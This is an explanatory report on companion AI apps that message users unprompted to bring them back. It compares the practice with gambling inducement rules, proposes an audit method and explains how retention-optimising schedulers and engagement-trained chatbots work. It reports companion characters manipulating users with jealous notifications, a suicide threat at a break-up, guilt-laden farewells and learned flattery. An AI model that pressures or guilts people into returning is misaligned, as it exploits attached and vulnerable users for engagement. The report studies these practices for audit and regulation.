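# Unsolicited Messages from Companion AI and Limits on Inducing People to Return

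## What companion outreach and gambling inducements are

Companion AI is a chatbot that a company designs, or a person uses, to sustain a simulated personal relationship across many conversations. The chatbot may play a friend, a romantic partner, a mentor or an invented character. Well-known examples of companion AI are Replika, Character.AI and Talkie. The user usually starts the conversation, but some companies also have the software write first, often to people who have stopped messaging it.

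One such message appears in guidelines for training customisable chatbots on Meta's platforms, which Business Insider reported on in July 2025. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* gives the guidelines' example of a film-loving bot, "The Maestro of Movie Magic", that messages a user unprompted. The bot opens with "I hope you're having a harmonious day!", then asks about new favourite soundtracks or composers and offers suggestions for the next movie night. The work was known as Project Omni at Alignerr, the data-labelling firm that worked with Meta on the training. Alignerr's guidelines said that the project would "provide value for users" and help "improve re-engagement and user retention". Meta described the feature as a test, with limits on whom the bots may write to and how often. SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send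 unsolicited messages to users* (2025) says the messages would appear on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram.

The greeting from the Maestro is outreach, a message that the product sends to a user who has not just written to it. It is also an in-character message, because its wording presents the companion, not the company, as the sender. Meta is the operator, the company that offers the product to users. A language model writes the text, and a separate scheduler decides who gets a message, when, and of which kind. Anyone who wants to limit outreach has to consider both, because a polite message can still be sent nine times a day.

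Retention, the aim that the guidelines mention, is the share of users who are still active a set number of days after a starting date. If 1,000 people first open an app on 1 March and 150 of them use it on 31 March, its 30-day retention is 15%. If messages bring back ten more of them that day, retention rises to 16%, whether or not those ten people welcomed the messages.

Some messages resemble outreach but are not outreach. A reminder the user asked for, such as one to take a tablet at nine, may arrive after hours of silence, but the user chose its subject and time. A service notice concerns the account, such as a failed payment or a change of terms, and the operator would send it even to a customer it did not want to win back. A follow-up question during a conversation may well prolong the chat, but the user is still there.

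Some cases are harder to classify. Someone who once turned on a daily greeting has asked for messages, but perhaps not for ones that become plaintive after a week without a reply. A notice that a subscription is about to expire starts to work as outreach when the character delivers it and adds that it will be lonely. Someone also has to decide how long a silence must last before a conversation counts as over.

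### How companion apps earn money

Companion apps make money from subscriptions, in-app currency and advertising, in varying proportions. MiniMax, the Chinese company that makes Talkie, lists all three as sources of income for its consumer products in its Hong Kong listing document. Character.AI sells a $9.99 monthly subscription that includes faster responses and voice calls with characters, according to Sacra, a firm that researches companies for investors. It has also begun to sell advertising in its social feed.

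In-app currency is virtual money that users buy or earn inside the app. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) found it in all five of the popular Android companion apps they examined: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. Users spend it on items for the character or on more and better generated content. The researchers point out that it obscures how much real money users have spent, and that a leftover balance gives them a reason to come back.

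Under any of these models, an absent user earns the operator little or nothing. A subscriber who stops visiting will probably cancel eventually, while a free user who returns may run into a limit and pay to lift it. With advertising, the visit itself can bring in revenue. Rauh and colleagues recorded a full-screen video advertisement in HiWaifu every time the user opened a chat. Meta also uses what people tell its chatbots to target advertisements elsewhere, which a critic quoted in Fortune (2025) thought probably strengthens the incentive to keep people chatting.

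Companion apps earn little per user on average. Sacra estimates that Character.AI was earning at a rate of $30 million a year in July 2025, with about 20 million monthly users, or $1.50 per user per year. Even if all of that came from subscriptions, about 250,000 people paying full price would account for it, a little over 1% of users. MiniMax reports a higher share, about one paying user for every sixteen monthly users across all its consumer products in the first nine months of 2025. So most of a returning user's value to the operator lies in the chance that they will start paying. An automated message costs so little that the operator can afford to send one to every user.

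A single developer can also build outreach into a companion product. *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2026) reports Noé Campo's description of Seewa AI, a companion site he built alone in three weeks. When a user has not replied for several days, the software sends an email that picks up their last conversation. Campo gave the example "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" Non-paying users get ten messages a day, and subscriptions cost $12.49 or $24.99 a month. At the time, Seewa AI had nearly 400 users and about $100 in monthly recurring revenue.

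Some apps also reward users for returning and for allowing notifications. Three of the five apps that Rauh and colleagues tested give users currency for the first visit of each day, and Linky and Paradot give it for turning on notifications.

### How many people use them

Estimates of the market differ by an order of magnitude, mostly because they measure different things. The analytics firm Appfigures, cited in BusinessGhana's *AI companion apps on track* (2025), counted 220 million downloads from the Apple and Google stores up to July 2025 and $221 million in consumer spending worldwide. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, put the sector's 2024 revenue in the United Kingdom alone at about £1.3 billion.

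App-store figures miss payments on websites such as Campo's. The broader estimates may also include companions built into larger products. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025), for example, included a portion of Snapchat's traffic and revenue because roughly 150 million of its 850 million users talk to its built-in companion. The scan covered 110 platforms with between 1.1 and 2.2 billion visits a month worldwide, according to a summary of the work, *The Hidden Risk of AI Platforms* (2026). The narrower count is probably the safer guide for a regulator looking at dedicated apps, though the wider one gives a sense of how much companionship happens elsewhere.

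Appfigures found that the top 10% of companion apps earned 89% of the revenue, and Rauh and colleagues cite a count of 337 active apps in July 2025. A rule that applied only to the top 34 or so apps would therefore cover most app-store revenue, but it would miss Seewa AI and similar services.

Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) reports that English-language companion apps have over 16 million daily users and 68 million monthly ones. On a typical day, about three in four of the month's users stay away, and a scheduler can choose which of them to send outreach messages.

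Few American adults use chatbots for companionship. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* and found that about half use chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 4% of American adults, or roughly ten million people, use them for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

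British figures show a similar tendency. Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports that 31% of regular users turn to language models for personal and emotional support, while a small minority talk to characters on companion apps. Autonomy found that four in five Britons aged 18 to 24 had interacted with an AI companion, but this includes anyone who has tried one and so gives little indication of regular use.

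Estimates of how many teenagers use chatbots for companionship vary widely with the question asked. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports that 16% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for casual conversation. McClain, Anderson and colleagues, writing about the same survey, report that 12% had used them for emotional support or advice. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, asked 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 a broader question. Nearly two-thirds said they use chatbots both for schoolwork and as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026).

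Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children's online safety, found in 2025 that 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion and 52% used one regularly. Its newest survey, in Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), found that 77% of teenagers used AI, but it counted chatbots and companions together, so the two results do not show a rise in companion use. Only 11% of the teenage users said that they enjoy AI "a lot". They may simply treat it as a tool, but the result is a reason not to take frequent return as proof of enjoyment. It is unknown how many of these users receive outreach.

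### What gambling regulators mean by their terms

Gambling regulators have dealt for years with companies that profit when customers return. In gambling regulation, an inducement is an offer or message meant to make someone start, resume or increase gambling. In Australia, New South Wales law forbids gambling advertisements that include any inducement "to participate, or to participate frequently", according to the state regulator, Liquor & Gaming NSW. When the state proposed to amend the definition, the law firm Gadens quoted it as covering "a credit, voucher, reward or other benefit".

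Free drinks for people at gaming machines are the clearest example of why such rules exist. Customers who receive them may "play longer and spend more than they ordinarily would", according to Liquor & Gaming NSW's *Compliance campaign targeting hotels and clubs providing free/discounted liquor*. The regulator is concerned about the extra play that the customer would not have chosen without the drink.

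Direct marketing means promotional messages sent to a particular person, for example by email, text or push notification, so it excludes advertising such as a poster at a racecourse. A text that offers a free bet to one lapsed customer is both direct marketing and an inducement. New South Wales also forbids operators from offering inducements to consent to gambling advertising (Liquor & Gaming NSW, 2023). Linky and Paradot reward users for turning on notifications, which a New South Wales bookmaker could not do, at least if the notifications carried advertising.

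Self-exclusion is a person's binding request that a service refuse them as a customer and send them no marketing for a set period. In Great Britain, the Gambling Commission requires operators to take all reasonable steps to keep self-excluded people from gambling and to stop marketing material from reaching them. After the period ends, the operator may not resume marketing until the customer makes what the Commission calls a "positive decision to return to gambling".

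A marker of harm is a recorded behaviour, such as steeply rising deposits, that gambling operators treat as a sign that a customer may be suffering harm. These markers matter for people who are in trouble and have not asked anyone to stop them.

Regulators built these tools because some customers want to stop while the operator keeps inviting them back. Someone may decide on Monday to stop gambling, then get a free bet offer on Friday, when their resolve is weaker. Self-exclusion keeps the Monday decision in force. Operators have still sent marketing to self-excluded customers by mistake, and the Gambling Commission's guidance lists reasons they have given for this.

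### When the message is the merchandise

A bookmaker's text message is separate from the bet it promotes, so if a regulator bans the message, customers can still open the site and bet. Companion AI sells conversation with a character, and a message from that character is part of the conversation. Someone who reads the Maestro's question about soundtracks has already started using the product, and replying continues that use. It is therefore unclear whether rules written for betting offers can restrain companion AI.

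One obstacle to applying gambling rules to companion apps is the rules' wording. A definition based on credits, vouchers or rewards would cover the coins that Linky hands out but not a message saying "I miss you", which offers no reward but may well be better at bringing users back. Another obstacle is what users want. A simulated friend that never gets in touch is less like a real one, and a person who lives alone may pay for an app partly because it writes to them. A ban on all outreach would deprive such a person of contact they value, whereas few gamblers would miss a bookmaker's texts.

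Some gambling rules, however, apply regardless of what a message offers. Self-exclusion starts with the customer's request, and the British duty covers marketing material of any kind. A companion app's operator could likewise turn off scheduled messages for one account without changing how the character behaves when the user opens the app. Campo's system sends its email because a user has been silent for several days, and an auditor can check for such a trigger without judging the message's tone. Operators will probably argue that a message from the character is the service itself, not marketing. A rule for companion apps would have to settle that question in its definitions.

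## Recording what companion apps send to absent users

The software that schedules a companion app's messages runs on the operator's servers, where outsiders cannot see it. A regulator may have the power to demand the message logs. An auditor without that power has to open an account, stop using it and log what arrives, or ask existing users what they have received. Test accounts give exact wording and times, but usually only for the first days of use. Long-standing users can describe months of messages, though often from memory.

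App-store reviews are a weaker source. Rauh and colleagues searched 13,984 Google Play reviews of the five apps they studied for complaints that matched their own observations. These included technical faults and dark patterns, meaning interface designs that serve the company by steering users against their own interests. For each app and each kind of problem, they read the 20 closest matches. On average, about 14 of the 20 reviews found in the searches for technical faults were relevant, compared with about six of 20 for each of the two main groups of dark patterns. Users often fail to notice dark patterns, and the researchers add that their search terms were more academic than the language people use in reviews.

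### A walk-through of five apps

The researchers, most of them at Trinity College Dublin, used test accounts for the main part of the study. They compiled a list of more than 130 apps from an earlier market scan and from searches for "ai companion" in the Irish and British Play Stores in November 2025. They kept the apps that openly simulate relationships and let users customise the character, then chose the five with the most users: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi.

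Researchers tested the apps in three rounds, using factory-reset Google Pixel 6a phones and accounts that nobody could trace to a researcher. A single researcher carried out each round from a script, so that every app was tested in much the same way. In the first round, the researcher created an account and one character. In the second, the researcher sent a few messages, tried the memory, voice and image features, and clicked through all the settings. In the third, the researcher bought a little in-app currency and a subscription, used the paid features, and followed the steps to cancel.

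The team also checked what each app did after 4 hours and after 25 hours without use. They noted any notifications, then reopened the app and sent a message to see how the character replied to a returning user. The notifications and replies can read alike, but only the notifications can prompt a user to return, since the replies come after the user is already back.

All the researchers annotated the first round to learn the method. For later rounds, two of them annotated each app independently, then met to compare notes. Their form asked, for example, whether a screen left out necessary information, whether it displayed one choice more prominently than another, and whether it presented the companion as having feelings. The second annotator's role was to catch what the first had missed, so the team did not insist on full agreement. Annotators disagreed on about 6% of the dark patterns on average,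 and on 12% of those that fitted no existing category. Some of those disagreements were about whether a practice, such as rewarding users for inviting friends, was just ordinary marketing.

The form had no question specifically about notifications. The findings on outreach are therefore scattered among 575 annotations under other headings, and the study does not report how many messages each app had sent after 4 or 25 hours.

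Linky still stood out, sending dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive. The app also lets users chat with one another, and the notifications did not make clear whether a person or an AI character was writing. The tester had to change at least four settings on two screens to turn the notifications off. The test account belonged to a man who wanted to talk to women, so other accounts might receive different notifications, although the sexual content began before the tester had stated a preference.

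Linky, one of the three apps that hand out daily coins, placed them on its subscription page, so users collecting them were likely to also see the paid plans. HiWaifu and Nomi gave no daily reward but still nudged users to return regularly. As examples of such nudges, Rauh and colleagues cite a character that expresses worry about the user's absence and an unprompted notification. They class all of this as "playing by appointment", a term from video game research for designs that tie play to the app's timetable.

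Some of the apps, probably no more than three of the five, had notifications switched on by default. The team recorded only five harmful defaults across all the apps, and these also included public profiles and a preselected paid chat model. Linky and Paradot give users coins for enabling notifications, which suggests that at least some of theirs start switched off.

Replika keeps a "diary" of what the character supposedly did and thought while the user was away. The researchers thought some entries primed users to discuss certain topics and disclose more about themselves. An entry that users see only after opening the app can't prompt them to return, but a notification about it could, so an auditor should look for both.

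The study's main limit is that its longest silence was 25 hours, so it would have missed an email like Seewa AI's, which goes out only after several days. The results cover new users of the Android versions in November 2025, and the researchers expect the apps to keep changing. They also point out that a few messages from a character show what the underlying model can produce, but not how often it does so.

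### What long-term users say they receive

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) of the University of Washington interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot. The interviews lasted about an hour each. All participants had been between 18 and 25 during the relationship, which lasted more than six months for nine of them. Thirteen then shared chat records. Each of them had a week to add screenshots to an online board with 13 prompts, one of which asked for a bedtime conversation. They chose what to show, though one person shared an entire chat history.

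The most detailed account of outreach came from a 21-year-old woman who used Character.AI. When she mentioned her boyfriend, the companion's replies turned jealous, so she began to call him "my boy best friend". Later, while visiting her boyfriend's city, she got notifications from the companion. One began "Hey, where are you?", another read "why are you with a person and not me right now?", and a third read "I could be better." She called it a "very masculine, protective response" and said she was not a big fan of it.

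She was one of the three who shared no chat records, so the wording comes from her memory and readers cannot check how long she had been silent. Phones also show a notification when a character answers a message the user has just sent. If she had written to the companion on the way and then put her phone down, the jealous lines were ordinary replies, and a rule on outreach would not cover them. "Hey, where are you?" does sound more like a message to someone who has gone quiet. The operator's logs would show when she had last written.

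Knowing who wrote the character would also help. Another woman's Character.AI companion told her what not to wear and threatened suicide when she tried to break up with it. A user had based it on a book character who had a mental illness. Possessive wording may therefore come from a persona the operator did not write, but the operator's scheduler still determines whether a message goes to someone who has stopped replying.

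One participant, a 20-year-old who used an app called Maoxiang, said its character would write to her first, sending "a few messages from time to time". She recognised that this "may partly be the platform trying to nudge me into chatting". But she also thought that a companion which had become emotionally invested might be more afraid of being ignored than the user was, because its sense of time depended almost entirely on their conversations. A label telling her that the messages were automated would probably have changed little, since she already suspected as much.

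Personal details seem to add to the effect. A woman who used the app BIMOBIMO said her companion would suddenly mention some small thing she had told him days or even much longer before, which made her feel he had "genuinely remembered". She was describing ordinary chats, but a scheduled message can draw on the same stored details.

Another participant logged back into Replika for the study, several years after she left. The companion wrote that it had been so long and added, "I've missed you." Rauh and colleagues looked for this kind of greeting to a returning user when they reopened each app.

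Interviews with sixteen people cannot show how common any of this is. Chen and Hiniker recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord and approached some people who had posted about their relationships, so intense users are probably overrepresented. Stigma may also have affected who took part and what they shared. An auditor can best use the interviews as a source of messages to test for, especially those that appear only after months of use.

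### The sending rules in Meta's Project Omni

More is public about the rules for sending messages from Meta's customisable chatbots than about the messages themselves. Business Insider obtained the rules from training documents at Alignerr. According to The Decoder's *Meta tests chatbots with proactive messaging to boost retention*, a bot could write first only to a user who had sent at least five messages within 14 days. It could send one follow-up, and if the user did not answer, the conversation ended. Meta described similar limits to TechCrunch, according to heise's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request*.

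According to Engadget, a Meta spokesperson told Business Insider that follow-ups also had to fit the bot's personality, keep a positive tone and avoid sensitive topics that the user had not raised. Freelancers at Alignerr simulated such messages in an internal Meta tool and checked that they were relevant, friendly and within the rules.

These limits are far stricter than any Linky appears to apply. They also exclude users who have written nothing for a month, because those users no longer meet the threshold.

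The reports differ on what the 14 days refer to. SiliconANGLE reports that the user must have sent the five messages within the last 14 days, while heise reports that the bot follows up only within 14 days of the user starting a conversation. If someone first wrote to a bot in January and sent it five more messages on 1 June, the bot could write on 10 June under SiliconANGLE's version, but under heise's only if the June messages counted as a new conversation. The difference may only reflect loose paraphrasing, but an auditor would need Meta's own wording to tell whether a given message broke the rule.

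A larger gap is what happens after a user replies. The rule blocks a second message when the user ignores the first. Someone who answers, even to say they are busy, has presumably restarted the conversation, and the bot may then be free to write again another day. The reports also mention no limit across bots, so a person who talks to six of them might receive six follow-ups. Researchers could easily check both points with test accounts.

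It is unclear whether Meta ever released the feature widely. The company declined to tell Business Insider which parts were already public, and SiliconANGLE could not establish whether users were seeing the messages. Teenagers should not receive them now because, according to Meta's help page *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, users under 18 can chat with the company's general assistant, Meta AI, but not with AI characters. Meta also ran 28 AI characters of its own for a year and a half and withdrew them in early 2025, after some people had found that they could not block them. Meta attributed the blocking problem to a bug.

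### Which products are known to write first

The table lists the products for which some record exists. It also covers rewards and in-app features that encourage users to return, since an auditor will find these alongside the messages.

| Product | What it sends or offers | How this is known |
|---|---|---|
| Linky | Dozens of notifications a day, often from an unclear sender; coins for daily visits and for enabling notifications | Test account (Rauh and colleagues) |
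| Paradot | Coins for daily visits and for enabling notifications | Test account (same study) |
| Replika | Coins for daily visits; a diary of the character's time alone | Test account (same study) |
| HiWaifu and Nomi | Nudges to return, such as expressions of worry or notifications | Test accounts (same study) |
| Character.AI | Jealous notifications | One user's memory (Chen and Hiniker) |
| Maoxiang | Occasional messages from the character | One user's interview (same study) |
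| Meta's customisable bots | One follow-up based on earlier chats | Training documents and Meta's confirmation of a test |
| Seewa AI | An email that picks up the last conversation | The developer's own description |

The entries for Character.AI and Replika contain little detail, although both products are well known. SiliconANGLE reported in July 2025 that both companies had experimented with reaching out to users and asking them questions, but it did not give the wording or timing of the messages.

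Even less is documented about ChatGPT and the companions offered by xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Three of Chen and Hiniker's participants had their relationship with ChatGPT and one with Grok, but the two people they quote about unprompted messages used Character.AI and Maoxiang. This is weak evidence about whether ChatGPT or Grok sends such messages, because the researchers asked about relationships in general.

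General assistants are worth testing because some now offer to take the initiative. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a personal agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". A suggestion about a goal the user has set may be close to a reminder they asked for, but it would be harder to defend if the agent sent it because the user had not opened the app for a week. A test account could show whether that happens.

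### How to run an audit

The following procedure builds on the walk-through by Rauh and colleagues and extends the silence from about a day to a month.

1. **Open the accounts.** Use factory-reset phones and a new email address for each account. Write down every notification setting, including any permission the phone itself asks for, before changing anything. Vary the user's stated gender and the kind of relationship, and include both free and paying accounts.
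2. **Plant some details.** Follow the same script on every account for several days and send the character well over five messages, so that a threshold like Meta's would not exclude the account. Mention a favourite film, a job interview on a particular date and a recent break-up. Change these details from one account to the next, so that any later reference to them is easy to trace.
3. **Stop writing.** On most accounts, do this without saying goodbye, because a farewell can set off messages of its own. De Freitas and colleagues found in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) that popular companion apps met 37% of farewells with a manipulative reply.
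4. **Log the silence.** Check after 4 and 25 hours, for comparison with the earlier study, and then after 3, 7, 14 and 30 days. Read the notifications on the phone's lock screen and look through emails and texts. Do not open the app, because that would end the silence.
5. **Reopen the app on day 30.** Save the greeting and whatever else is waiting inside, such as diary entries or messages from strangers. Keep these apart from the outreach.
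6. **Look for the off switch.** Count the settings and screens that a user must go through to stop all outreach, and check whether the character still replies normally afterwards.
7. **Code the messages.** Two people should do this separately and then compare their sheets, keeping a note of where they disagreed.

Using more test accounts makes a message easier to detect, because an operator may send it to only some users. Suppose the scheduler picks one in five silent users at random to receive a message saying "I miss you". Each test account then has an 80% chance of not receiving it, and the chance that five accounts all miss it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With 14 accounts, that chance falls to about 4%. Five accounts receiving nothing is therefore weak evidence that the app doesn't send the message, whereas one captured message shows that it does.

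### The coding sheet, with three examples

For each message, the coder copies the text and notes the time, the channel and the hours since the user last wrote. Five more fields describe the message.

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Sender | The company, the user's own companion, another character, a human user, or unclear |
| Claimed feeling | None, goodwill, longing or worry, or jealousy or distress |
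| Reward offered | None, or the item offered, such as coins, a discount or pictures |
| Link to earlier disclosures | None, a topic, or a personal circumstance, with the user's original words |
| Ease of switching off | The number of settings and screens, and whether normal chat survives |

Coders should record the feeling stated in the message, not how they think a user would react to it. The last field describes the app more than the message, so coders need to fill it in only once per channel.

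The three messages below are the greeting from Meta's "Maestro of Movie Magic", the Character.AI notification asking why the user was "with a person and not me", and a Linky message asking whether the user wanted to see nudes.

| Field | Meta's Maestro | Character.AI | Linky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The user's companion | The user's companion | Unclear, a character or a human |
| Claimed feeling | Goodwill | Jealousy | None |
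| Reward offered | None | None | Pictures |
| Link to earlier disclosures | A topic, film music | A personal circumstance, her boyfriend | None visible |
| Ease of switching off | Not reported, but ignoring the message should end it | Not reported | At least four settings on two screens |

Some of these entries are debatable. The Maestro offers film recommendations, which a strict coder might call a reward. The sheet lists "none" because this bot recommends films in any conversation. Pictures count as a reward because the user has to come back to get them. Companion apps often charge for images, so the offer may also lead to a payment screen. Coders should write down whatever rule they choose before they start and apply it to every app.

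Recording "unclear" is itself a finding. Chen and Hiniker recall that some dating services sent notifications such as "someone likes you" to draw people back or sell them a subscription, and that Match Group came under a permanent order from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, over such practices. A Linky user who cannot tell whether a person is writing is in a similar position to the dating service users who received those notifications.

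Adding the fields up into a single score would be a mistake, because different rules would stop different messages. A ban on rewards would stop only the Linky message, and a ban on claims of jealousy would stop only the one from Character.AI. Neither ban would stop the Maestro's greeting, although Alignerr's guidelines name retention as one of its purposes. Restraining that kind of message would require limits on when and how often the bot may write, like those in Meta's own rules.

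## Tracing outreach to what the system is trained to maximise

A message such as "I miss you" on the third day of silence can have several causes. An employee may have written a rule that sends it to everyone on day three. A scheduler may have learned that this user tends to come back after a message. The language model may write longingly because its training favoured replies that kept people talking, or the person who created the character may have asked for someone clingy. Each cause needs a different fix. Removing the day-three rule, for example, doesn't change how the character greets a user who comes back unprompted.

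### Four layers that can produce a message

| Layer | What it decides | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule written by staff | Who gets a message, and after how long | The rule itself in the code or settings; accounts with the same silence receive the message at the same point |
| Learned scheduler | Whom to message, when, or with which text | The definition of success in the training code; logs of the options it weighed; timing that differs between users and shifts over months |
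| Language model trained on engagement | The wording | The reward used in training; samples from versions before and after that training |
| Character prompt | The persona's attitudes and manner | The text of the prompt; the same model playing a different character |

Most messages probably involve more than one component. A fixed rule seems to trigger Seewa AI's email, but a language model presumably writes the text. Meta's threshold for follow-ups is also a fixed rule, but a learned scheduler could still choose among the users who meet it.

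Conversations alone reveal little about the operator's aims. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would best explain observed behaviour. They applied it to 47 Replika and 98 Character.AI conversations donated by users, and to a controlled study of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. When users were distressed, Replika consistently asked follow-up questions and offered warmth, while Character.AI had no dominant strategy. The researchers attributed Character.AI's result to the mixture of user-created personas in the data.

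Chu and colleagues say that their method cannot recover a platform's training objective from transcripts. The donated files also lacked the characters' settings, so nobody could tell which behaviour came from the model and which from the prompt. A regulator who wants to know what a company trains its system to maximise will need the company's training documents and code.

### How a scheduler learns

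A scheduler that learns usually faces what computer scientists call a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A player has a bag of tokens and many machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. The player can sensibly try many of them, keep count of the winnings, and gradually move most of the tokens to the best ones.

Duolingo, the language-learning app, has published an unusually full account of applying this to notifications. Its staff wrote a pool of practice reminders, and the software used to pick one at random. In 2020, Yancey and Settles described a replacement in *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications*. Reduced to its basic steps, such a scheduler works as follows:

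1. It picks a reminder from the pool for each learner, trying a range of them at first.
2. It records whether the learner then completes a lesson. In the data that Duolingo Research released, a success meant doing so within two hours.
3. It raises the score of reminders that did well and lowers the score of the others.
4. It picks high-scoring reminders more often the next day, while still trying some alternatives.

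Duolingo's engineers studied about 200 million reminders sent over five weeks and had to correct for two problems. One was that many learners complete a lesson whatever the app sends them. As a hypothetical example, suppose one reminder goes only to people with long streaks, 60% of whom would practise anyway, and another goes to lapsed learners, 5% of whom would. If the engineers only counted lessons, the first reminder would look better. They therefore compared each reminder only with others sent to the same type of learner. This brings the score closer to the lift, which is the increase in the chance of returning that the message itself causes.

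The other problem was that learners respond less to a reminder they have just seen, while a conventional bandit finds the best option and repeats it. The engineers lowered a reminder's score after a learner saw it and let the score recover over time, using the same curve the company uses to model how people forget words. Within weeks, more learners were completing lessons, and tens of thousands of new learners returned who otherwise might not have.

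Duolingo's algorithm chose the text of a reminder, but a bandit can also choose who receives a message. The delivery company DoorDash describes using a bandit to decide which couriers to message about available work. It tries a range of couriers and then concentrates on those who respond. DoorDash's engineers preferred this to a model that predicts who will respond, because such a model would keep messaging couriers already known to be responsive and never try the others.

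A system can also learn when to send messages. In *Is now a good time?*, O'Brien, Wu and colleagues describe a system at Twitter that decided when to send push notifications. Too many can lead people to switch them off, so the system had to weigh a visit today against losing the ability to notify that person later. It improved retention in a test on the live service.

More recent work makes retention the explicit target. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, defines the reward as 1 if the user returns and is active within a set time and 0 otherwise. A companion app could use the same definition.

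None of these companies sells companionship, and there seems to be no public information on whether Replika, Linky or Character.AI uses a learned scheduler. Linky's notifications could come from a simple timer.

### An invented example of who gets the message

The following figures are invented. Suppose a companion app's scheduler considers each silent user once a day and applies one rule:

send if lift × value of a session > expected cost of opt-outs

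A session is worth $0.10 to the operator. Each message carries a 0.2% risk that the user turns off notifications for good, which would cost the operator $2 in lost visits. The expected cost per message is therefore 0.002 × $2 = $0.004.

| | Casual user | Attached user |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of returning today without a message | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Chance of returning today with a message | 0.07 | 0.42 |
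| Lift | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Expected gain | $0.002 | $0.012 |
| Expected cost | $0.004 | $0.004 |
| Decision | Do not send | Send |

The scheduler messages anyone with a lift above 0.04. If 1,000 of 10,000 silent users are attached, messaging all 10,000 loses the operator $10 a day, while messaging only the attached users earns $8. A scheduler that experiments will drift towards messaging only the attached users. This can happen without anyone intending it and without a field labelled "attached", because the software can identify these users by their weekly hours of chat or a habit of late-night sessions.

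Attached users don't always have a high lift. Someone who opens the app every morning will come back anyway, so a message to them gains almost nothing. Lift is highest for people who would have stayed away that day but come back if the app messages them. Some of them forgot and are pleased to hear from the character, while others are trying to quit. The rule treats both groups the same way because it counts only the visit.

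This kind of scheduler also sends more notifications when they are harder to turn off. If an awkward menu like Linky's cuts the risk of an opt-out from 0.2% to 0.05%, the expected cost in the example falls to $0.001, and the casual user now gets the message as well.

Whether attached users of real companion apps have a higher lift is an empirical question, and the operators are best placed to answer it.

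### Training the chatbot on engagement

Chai Research, which runs a companion app with millions of users, published an early account of optimising the chatbot itself in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The researchers further trained GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters, on novels and other literature because they had found that ordinary conversational data made it bland.

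They then built a reward model, a second and much smaller model that scores candidate replies. They trained it on users' behaviour, so they needed no paid raters. One version predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would not press the button that generates a different reply, and a third whether both would happen. In the live app, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the user saw only the one with the highest score. The chatbot's own parameters stayed the same.

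The company measured the effect with an A/B test, which assigns users at random to different versions of a product. Each group had at least 10,000 new users, and the test lasted 30 days. The table gives the changes relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
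| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of users would otherwise have remained after 30 days, a 30.3% increase would raise that to about 13%. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. The paper reads like a draft, with an "X" in place of a few numbers, but the retention results are complete.

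The version that lengthened conversations the least raised retention twice as much as the version that predicted continued conversation. A company could therefore truthfully say that it trains only for replies that satisfy people, and still get most of the increase in retention. Irvine and colleagues treated users' return as a sign of enjoyment and did not measure whether users were better off.

Meta has since described a much larger effort in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which covers 15 successive versions of the model behind user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. These are apparently the same family of chatbots as in Project Omni. The team measured engagement breadth, roughly how regularly people used the characters during a test week, and engagement depth, how much they used them if they used them at all. Seven of the eight versions released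 after the public launch in July 2024 improved on both measures. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Meta's main reward came from trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. Meta also built models to predict whether a user would reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, but used these predictions only to help choose which sample replies to train on, not as a direct training target. People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when flattery and goodnights are common, so a chatbot trained directly on that signal would learn to flatter.

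Engagement depth fell by 2.9% with the twelfth version, even though the reward model for user traffic scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range of 50% to 65%. Training had fitted the model to the reward model more than to users' preferences. Nie and colleagues now aim to keep this win rate below 65%. The limit guards against changes that lower engagement, but it would do little to catch a version that raised engagement by making users feel guilty for leaving. Meta's separate safety checks would have to catch that.

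Both papers concern replies, but if the same model also writes the outreach, its tendencies will probably carry over to those messages. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) gives an idea of what those tendencies might be. It found that, in the logs of some very heavy users, conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. Claims by the chatbot to be sentient were also associated with longer conversations. People who want a long romantic chat may account for both the romance and the length, so this doesn't show that romance keeps users talking. But a reward model that predicts whether users will continue learns from correlations, so it would probably score romantic replies highly even if romance doesn't cause users to stay.

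### Learning to treat some users differently

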